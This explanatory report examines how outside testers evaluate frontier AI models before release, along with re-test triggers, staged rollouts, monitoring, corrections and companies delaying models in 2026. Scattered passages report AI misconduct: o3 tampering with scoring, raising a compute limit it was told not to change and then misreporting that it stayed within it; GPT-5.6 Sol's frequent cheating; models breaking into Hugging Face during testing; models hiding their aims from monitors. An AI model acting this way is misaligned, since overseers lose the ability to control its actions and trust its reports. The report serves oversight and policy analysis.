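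Most of these times are second-hand, taken from the list that the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked. For o3, OpenAI's system card confirms the 15 days, while METR wrote of "only three weeks", perhaps because it counted time spent on analysis. The list leaves out models whose developers published no testing time, so it has only one entry for Google DeepMind, "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and none for xAI.

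The table suggests that outside testers usually get between a few days and three weeks, with no steady decline. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days within five months.

The time testers get before a release is short by the standards the field has set itself. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Since the start of 2025, only METR's access to GPT-5 has come close. It began on 10 July, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but METR had to deliver its preliminary results on the 17th of those days. Another standard, AEF-1, also gives a figure of 20 business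 days, but for "substantially novel systems", so a minor update might need less.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop. It had received its first checkpoint 12 days before the launch and a second one two days after the first. Anthropic released the model anyway and reported the lack of an assessment in the system card. Most testers who run short of time still publish some result, and readers can't tell which experiments the testers left out.

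A test also has to finish early enough for the developer to act on the results. OpenAI had six days between METR's preliminary results for GPT-5 and the release. That is enough time to tighten a filter or postpone a launch, but probably not to retrain the model and test it again. Post-training alone took about nine days for Olmo 3, a much smaller model.

All the rows cover new models, although METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement on GPT-5. None covers an update to an existing model, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. There is no comparable public record of how long outsiders test such updates, if they test them at all.

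### Testers' working conditions

The number of days testers get is a poor measure of how much work they can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks, and that several often had to share one connection to the model with a usage limit. They quickly reached the limit and couldn't run large evaluations before the launch.

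A rough calculation shows how much sharing a token limit can slow testing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included 90 tasks from its main set of software problems. METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. At 5 million tokens per attempt, one attempt at each task uses 450 million. With a hypothetical limit of 100 million tokens a day, a tester working alone would finish in four and a half days. Three testers sharing the limit equally would each need thirteen and a half days to run the same tasks, which is longer than many of the times in the table. One attempt at each task also gives little evidence, because a model's output is partly random.

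Money limits testing too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI developer suggested instead that its model could search the open internet for vulnerabilities to exploit. Existing tests are becoming less useful because nearly all the best models score highly on them, so a tester who has a week may have to use much of it writing harder questions.

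Outside testers also depend on developers' goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access is at the developer's discretion and that testers rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and that this leads to short testing times and limited access. If he is right, public complaints probably understate the problem, since a tester who complains risks getting less access next time.

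Contracts limit what testers can publish. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says it understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Some other testers are paid by the companies whose models they test.

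### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, then give it to a panel of outside experts. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they had expertise in and chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged their grades.

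One of the six areas is risk assessment, which covers how a company tests its current flagship model:

| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations for the models the panel graded. None had run a human uplift trial on those models. Such a trial measures how much more harm people could do with a model's help than without it.

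These grades are a poor measure of testing time, which is only one part of the evidence on outside testing before release. Outside testing is one of six indicators in this area; another is rewards for people who find faults. The experts also rely on what companies disclose, so a company that tests well in secret would get a bad grade. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, and the institute can't verify the answers of those that did.

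In their survey answers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks and at most three. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so OpenAI's answer may cover only later models, or METR's access may not have been continuous. Both companies capped testers' use, but at higher limits than ordinary customers have. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

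### Whether a short test means an unsafe release

Automated tests cover more in a day than people can, so a week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a month did in 2022. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Such tools raise the speed at which testers find faults, which is *k* in the formula in "How the cost of delay shortens testing".

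Developers can also begin testing during training. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes how companies increasingly run automated evaluations throughout development instead of relying on one final check. Testers who already know an earlier checkpoint well can then spend the days before a launch on what has changed.

Testing an earlier version of a model works only if somebody also tests the final version, because later training can weaken the model's refusals, as experiments by Qi and colleagues showed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI released the same versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that went through their last round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round but described the changes.

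Short tests can find serious faults. In its two or three weeks with o3, METR caught the model cheating in about 1% of its task attempts. On a task to make a piece of software run faster, it tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs, for instance by changing how the time was measured. Apollo Research gave o3 a job with a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

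Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with noticing something odd, forming an explanation and building an experiment to check it. Apollo Research had no time for that work with Claude Opus 4.6. METR had a milder version of this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether different supporting software would improve the model's results, but couldn't complete a fully fair comparison during its assessment. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that training had not taught the model to hide relevant information, without verifying them independently.

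The tools that make testing faster have faults. Kumari reports that, according to Anthropic, AI models that judge other models' answers can overlook harmful information and tend to prefer long answers. A November 2026 Anthropic paper also gives an example of misuse that single-question tests miss, in which a user prepares a romance scam by pretending to help a widowed relative find a partner. The plan becomes clear only when the questions are read together, because each one looks harmless by itself.

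Testing a long conversation need not take testers much time, however. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, and this simulation can run without a person present. Someone still has to think of the romance scam, or another way harmless questions can add up to a harmful plan, before the simulation can test for it. Expert time is therefore harder to replace than the time needed to run the tests.

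More time wouldn't solve every problem either. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A longer test with the same tasks would have produced more cheating and left the time horizon about as uncertain.

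A short testing period is a stronger warning sign for some releases than for others. A week may be plenty for a modest change to a familiar model if the developer has good automated tests. If the model has new abilities or behaves in ways testers don't understand, a week may be too short even to design the right tests.

### The case against testing at release

Some testers think the debate over how many days they get before launch focuses on the wrong date. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before sale works well for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals and sabotage the company's research. Testing after months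 of internal use can't prevent harm that occurs during those months.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also thinks a capable model with bad goals will already do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. After the incident, Hobbhahn wrote on X, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

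OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Meta's outside testing finished before broad internal use began. If METR and Hobbhahn are right, this difference may matter more than whether a tester had one week or three. "Decisions to hold a model back while rivals release" discusses waiting periods before internal use.

METR wants developers to forecast the abilities of future models, protect the weights better, disclose more about models they haven't released, and test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely. It still considers testing before release necessary, because such testing can prevent harm by customers, such as cybercrime. The release date remains the right deadline for finding faults like GPT-4o's flattery, since the harm begins when the public starts using the model.

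Testing models before internal use would not remove the pressure to shorten the tests. Developers use their new models to write code and do research, so delaying internal use would slow their own work. Customers and journalists also would not see a company skip the tests.

METR has tried two ways of making its assessments depend less on a launch date. The first was to assess future models in advance. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months and judged that further models would pose a low risk of the kinds it studied if progress followed past trends. An assessment like this can cover many small updates at once. METR projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol two months later were too uncertain to show whether that limit had held.

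METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI systems automating research, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR had more time for this review than a rushed pre-release test allows, but its page on the review dates from May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

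## Release methods that limit the harm from each change

Repeating every test after every change would take too long, so developers have to decide which changes need full tests. They will sometimes decide wrongly and release a faulty change. The harm then depends on how many people have the new version, how soon the developers notice the fault and how quickly they can withdraw the change.

### When a change requires new tests

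A re-test trigger is a rule that sets how large a change must be before a developer repeats its safety tests. Early triggers were numerical. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements, according to the list of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

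Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. A model trained with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The measure suits new models, but post-training uses too little computation to affect it much. The 21 days of extra post-training that produced Olmo 3.1 used about a tenth as much computation as Olmo 3's pre-training. Raising effective compute fourfold through computation alone would take about 30 updates of that size, so a time limit applies to such updates sooner.

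In October 2024, Anthropic extended its time limit between tests from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. Requiring more frequent tests can therefore make them worse if the same people have to run them.

The newer triggers depend on judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also reports every three to six months on all its publicly available models, so a small update eventually gets some attention, though perhaps months after people start using it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

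OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated system that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that the company's existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model, significant new features, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A group of OpenAI's leaders decides unclear cases.

OpenAI runs quick automated tests on every system the framework covers and adds slower work by experts when it wants more evidence. But whether the framework covers an incremental update depends partly on an increase in capability, which somebody has to measure first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap by allowing for lighter tests when the company releases an updated model, though OpenAI says only that it "may" run them. OpenAI (2026) published this second framework in May to explain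 how it meets its legal duties, and kept the first as the basis for managing the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so what triggers these tests may change.

If a developer compares each version of a model only with the one before it, many small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a full test. Suppose each update raises the model's score on a dangerous task by 5%, and a 20% increase triggers a full test. After ten updates, the score is 63% higher and no update has triggered a test. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the fourth update triggers a test.

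Anthropic's rule is closer to the second method, because it compares a new model with those it has already analysed. However, an analysis in a system card counts, so a brief one with each release could keep raising the baseline. OpenAI's rule refers to a fixed level of capability. A series of small steps would eventually reach that level, but this would be noticed only if somebody measured them.

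These triggers would probably miss a change like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's covers harms such as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model's behaviour can get much worse without the model becoming any more capable. Developers need a separate rule for behavioural faults, and the simplest is to run the automated behavioural tests on every version.

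### When an old result still applies

Developers can sometimes apply a test result from one model to a similar one. They often distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a distilled, quantised or fine-tuned version of a model that fell below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, unless it has reason to think that capability has risen significantly.

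This is reasonable for a model that can't do serious harm. If a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a compressed copy of it probably can't either. But if the original can do serious harm, its safety depends on filters and on refusals, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken. A developer can then assume that the new version is still dangerous, but can't assume that its safeguards still work.

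OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, with little new stress-testing in most cases. This is easier to justify for a separate filter than for the model's own refusals, because the filter stays the same when the model changes. But a new model may phrase a harmful answer in a way the filter has not encountered.

Developers also reuse the written analysis. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report that European rules require. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under those rules, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a model that will soon no longer be the company's most capable.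 But a company that releases models often can use this exception often, and customers may keep using the older model long after the new one arrives.

### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. How much harm this prevents depends on how the developer learns about faults.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a product, and a new version does something harmful in one of every 100,000. The developer notices the problem after 50 incidents and needs another day to withdraw the version. If all users have the new version, the first 50 incidents take a little over an hour and another 1,000 happen during the withdrawal, for a total of 1,050. If 1% of users have it, the first 50 take five days, but only ten more happen during the withdrawal, for a total of 60.

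Releasing to a small group first slows the harm, so less of it happens while the developer reacts, but it doesn't reduce the number of incidents needed to reveal the fault. The developer has to wait five days, and one that widened access after two would have had only about 20 incidents and noticed nothing. The cost of delay can lead developers to shorten the stages of a release, just as it leads them to shorten the tests before it.

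Even a slow rollout can miss rare faults. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and a new version fails once in ten million, a full release would produce ten incidents a day, but a trial on 1% of conversations would produce only about one every ten days. Developers also learn little from a small trial if they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on small groups first, and those users liked it.

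Developers can choose the first group at random or select people they trust. A random group resembles the people who will get the version later, so it helps find ordinary faults. A trusted group is better when the main danger is misuse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to every customer it had approved for advanced security work.

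Each week of delay before wider access also gives software makers time to repair flaws that a malicious user could find with the same model. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox, and that it helped produce working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes. But vetted customers are unlikely to try what a criminal would, so a first month without incidents among them is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop criminals.

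In an opt-in trial, volunteers use an unfinished version. They know it may be faulty, and many will describe what bothers them. But they tend to be enthusiasts. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may never join a trial of its next version, even though a change in its personality could affect that person most.

A staged release can begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computer systems, practical work by its own staff, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases.

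### Monitoring and corrections after release

Staged release depends on monitoring, because a developer must notice a problem before it can stop the release. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. When computing power is scarce, a company that monitors this closely has less capacity to sell.

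An update can also make monitoring less effective. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI notes that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If new training makes the reasoning less revealing, monitors may raise fewer alarms even though the model commits just as many violations. So before deploying a model, OpenAI also tests how well its monitors detect bad behaviour.

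Once a developer has found a problem, it can do many things short of switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the options into five groups:

| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or keep access only for approved customers |
| Limit how often people use the model | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter answers, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model |
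| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, or destroy it |

In one hypothetical case, a company makes a small change, raising the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Programs that chain many prompts together had stalled at the old limit, but they now work well enough for people to use them to run political destabilisation campaigns and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, while it identifies the attackers. Retesting the model would not have revealed this danger, because the model had not changed.

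O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from repairing its cause. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the developer can close the account at once. But if that person has already circulated the design, containment has failed, and the developer can only try to prevent the next case. These responses work only while the developer controls access to the model, because it can't recall an open model from the people who have downloaded it.

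Developers may hesitate to correct a model because doing so can reduce their revenue, damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. A full shutdown may break the products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Some contracts also require the service to be available for a minimum share of the time, which O'Brien and colleagues fear could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

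Withdrawing a model becomes harder over time as more customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing in advance to make the decision easier. Developers can write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, arrange substitutes for customers whose work is critical, and agree on who may order a shutdown at night. They can also make some corrections automatic. In another hypothetical case, when customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, most of them lose access. An automatic rule takes effect before anyone can object on commercial grounds, but if it is too sensitive, staff will get used to false alarms and start ignoring them.

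Rollback is often the least disruptive way to withdraw an update, because customers keep a working product. The developer has to keep the old version ready to run, along with its prompt, filters and tools. Rollback also restores the old version's faults, as it did with GPT-4o. It does not undo what the new version has already done, so any files a faulty assistant deleted will still be missing, and any misleading notes it saved about a user will still be there, when the old version returns.

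### Fixed snapshots and moving names

Businesses that build products on a model can sometimes decide when to accept an update. Their software specifies a model by name in each request. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a version with fixed weights, or it may be an alias, which the developer can point to a newer version.

*The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes how model names work at two companies. Anthropic's model names refer to fixed snapshots. Google offers stable versions, which usually don't change, and "latest" names, which it moves to new releases. Google gives notice before changing a "latest" name in a way that would break customers' software, but a change in how often the model refuses requests might matter to a hospital or a school even if it doesn't break any software.

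A snapshot, or fixed version of a model, lets a business test the new version beside the old one and switch when it is ready. This would have prevented the trouble with GPT-4's formatting marks in June 2023. Earlier tests also remain useful with a snapshot. If a public agency tests one on Friday and gets different answers on Monday, it can rule out new weights as the cause.

The disadvantage is that a snapshot keeps its faults. If the developer discovers that a version gives dangerous medical advice, customers on the alias get the fix immediately, while those on the snapshot have to move to a new version themselves. Many will put this off because they must retest their own products. The developer can force them to move by retiring the old version, though this may suddenly break software that depends on it.

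A business might use a snapshot where mistakes are expensive and an alias where it mainly wants the best current answers. In either case, it should record which version it tested. People who use a chatbot through an app rarely have this choice and usually get the new version when the developer releases it.

Even when a business uses a snapshot, the developer may still be able to change the system layer, such as a filter or the computing power available for an answer. The business has to ask exactly what the snapshot fixes to know whether its old tests still apply.

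### What happened at Firefox and CrowdStrike

Software companies moved to rapid updates long before AI developers did. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a major version of its Firefox browser every six weeks, instead of spending a year or more on each. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues used crash reports and bug records from 2010 and 2011 to compare versions from before and after the switch. With the faster schedule, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started it.

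Mozilla released a new version every six weeks but still tested each feature for months, because it prepared several versions at once. New features went through a series of trial versions with progressively more users, spending about six weeks in each. AI developers can overlap their tests in the same way if they have enough people, since each version in preparation needs its own testers.

Rapid releases also changed how Firefox was tested. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) examines 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012, covering five traditional releases and nine rapid ones. Under the rapid schedule, testers worked more continuously and concentrated on the riskiest features and regressions. They also ran a less varied set of tests and worked more to deadlines, and Mozilla found it harder to build a large community of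 testers.

The Firefox studies moderately support rapid updates, but they compare one project before and after it sped up its releases, with no similar project that kept its old schedule. Crashes are also unusually easy to detect, because the browser can report them automatically. The narrower range of tests is more worrying for AI, because gaps in testing contributed to the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

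On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without staging it, which crashed Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The update was one of the small files that Falcon frequently receives to describe new threats. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Machines that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

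CrowdStrike tested new versions of the Falcon program and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But these protections didn't apply to the small files, which went to everyone at once after an automatic check. A fault in the check let the bad file through. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages too and to give customers more control over when they received them.

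AI developers risk repeating CrowdStrike's mistake if they stage new models carefully but send a new system prompt or filter to everyone at once. Unlike CrowdStrike, they can usually restore the service by withdrawing the bad version from their own servers. Staging CrowdStrike's small update files would have delayed protection for some customers, because a file that describes a new attack can't protect a machine until it arrives. But sending the faulty file to 1% of machines for even an hour would have exposed the fault, which crashed computers almost immediately.

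### The case for learning through release

Defenders of early release argue that some faults appear only in use. O'Brien and colleagues, who mainly study how to respond to dangerous models, give several reasons for this besides the variety of uses. Some faults arise only when a model interacts with other software, other organisations or determined attackers. Others take time to develop, for instance because criminals need months to work out a new method.

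If those faults appear only after release, waiting longer delays both their discovery and the product's benefits. It is better to find them while the model is fairly weak and has few users than after years of private development have made it powerful. Small, frequent releases also make each surprise smaller and give the public, the courts and other companies time to adjust.

OpenAI has long made a version of this argument, calling the approach "iterative deployment". When it published the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) said that releasing models this way had helped it improve its safety measures, and that it was becoming more careful as its systems grew more powerful. The claim that these releases improved safety is plausible, since OpenAI's millions of users have found jailbreaks that its staff missed, but OpenAI also had a financial interest in the practice.

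In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) applies the same reasoning to safety policies. He argues that companies should publish imperfect commitments early and revise them often, because mature methods for managing AI risks could take decades to develop. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) Anthropic has developed its policy in much this way, including four revisions between April and July 2026.

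Karnofsky's argument is about policies and doesn't justify releasing models early. He points out that solid evidence about some dangers may be impossible to get until a system clearly poses them, and by then the risk may already be significant. An early draft of a safety policy can reduce the kind of risk that an early model release can create. Frequent revision doesn't always make a policy stricter. Anthropic, for example, chose to test less often after learning that its three-month trigger was producing poor tests.

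### Which risks developers can learn about through use

Learning through release works when people notice the harm, it starts small, and the developer can reverse it. The table gives a rough judgement of how well some harms meet these conditions.

| Harm | Do people notice it? | Does it start small? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that no longer runs | Usually within hours | Yes | Mostly |
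| Flattery and bad advice | Often late | Usually | It can change the model, but not what people did on its advice |
| Fake intimate images | The victim may find out late | One victim at a time, but copies spread | No |
| Help with a cyberattack | Often only after the attack | Not always | No |
| Help with a biological weapon | Perhaps only after people fall ill | No | No |
| Sabotage by a model that hides its aims | Perhaps never | Unclear | Unclear |

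Code that no longer runs meets all three conditions, so the case for quick updates is strongest for programming tools. Flattery meets them only partly, because the people it harms most may not complain.

OpenAI recognises in its own rules that iteration has limits. It tracks a risk most closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It places biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself in this group. OpenAI accepts that it may need strong safeguards against new dangers of this kind before they have ever caused harm.

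Slow social harm is hard to limit for another reason. If a chatbot gradually makes its users worse at judging evidence, no single conversation counts as an incident, and there may be no point at which a monitor should raise an alarm. By the time researchers have measured the effect, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and nobody will know which version to withdraw.

Staged release would not work on a model that hides its aims. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such a model might recognise tests and monitoring and behave well until it could escape them. It could do the same in the early stages of a release, so the developer would learn almost nothing from an uneventful first month.

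## Decisions to hold a model back while rivals release

A developer that fears irreversible harm can withhold a model from the public altogether. This can prevent more harm than a staged release, but the developer gives up more, because rivals may release similar models in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies that let them take their rivals' behaviour into account. Yet both held models back in 2026, and by the end of November both wanted industry-wide rules.

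### What the companies have promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, contains no such promise. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

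Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI had made a narrower exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework to say it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, judge that weaker requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

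Both companies are reasoning about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose one unprotected model gives criminals a 4% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a second would raise the chance to 5%. A company that holds back the second model lowers the yearly risk by only one percentage point.

This reasoning applies well to misuse, because criminals can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, but less well to loss of control, because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make a company's own model behave better. Every company after the first can also use it as an excuse. If five more companies each add one percentage point to the chance of disaster, the total reaches 9%, even though each company added little.

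Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for announcing the change in advance. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for the new version. He thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers goals the company aims for but does not guarantee.

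The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz points out that if safety requires the measures recommended for everyone, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic would reply that no company can make the industry safe alone, but that doesn't explain which of those measures it can't reasonably adopt before its rivals do.

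### What developers held back in 2026

Anthropic held models back before it had any written policy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

The table lists the main delays of 2026 and what rivals released at about the same time. Google's release dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

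| Delay | When | Rivals' releases at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | February to June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | About two weeks, until 9 July | xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Google's first Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
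| Anthropic postpones pre-training of its next model | November to January | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

In April, Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public and limited access to it. An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's critique of the company. Limited access therefore depends on good security as well as a careful choice of customers. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. But the company kept selling other versions of Claude during those months, so its customers could still get improvements.

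The US government requested two of the year's restrictions. It told Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of what the models could do in cyberattacks, and Anthropic later released them again. OpenAI then restricted an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that the government could assess it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that, in tests before the public release, UK AISI found ways around all the model's cyber safeguards within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with these workarounds before the release.

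OpenAI probably lost few customers because of the delay. Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 came out in the same week as the public version of GPT-5.6, but neither seemed generally as capable as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government had also restricted Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, weeks earlier. But the government's requests didn't cover Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, which released Kimi K3 that month and narrowed the gap with the leading American models.

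The break-in at Hugging Face in July prompted several of the later pauses. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Its September pause was broader and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026) but hasn't published a figure.

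On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By 25 November, about eight weeks later, it was selling a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose price Parekh (2026) quotes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The quick replacement may mean that OpenAI repaired the fault promptly or accepted more risk the second time.

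### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic announced the last delay in the table on 30 November. It had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he wants. He said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't finished.

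Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. This delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model as well.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research intended to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

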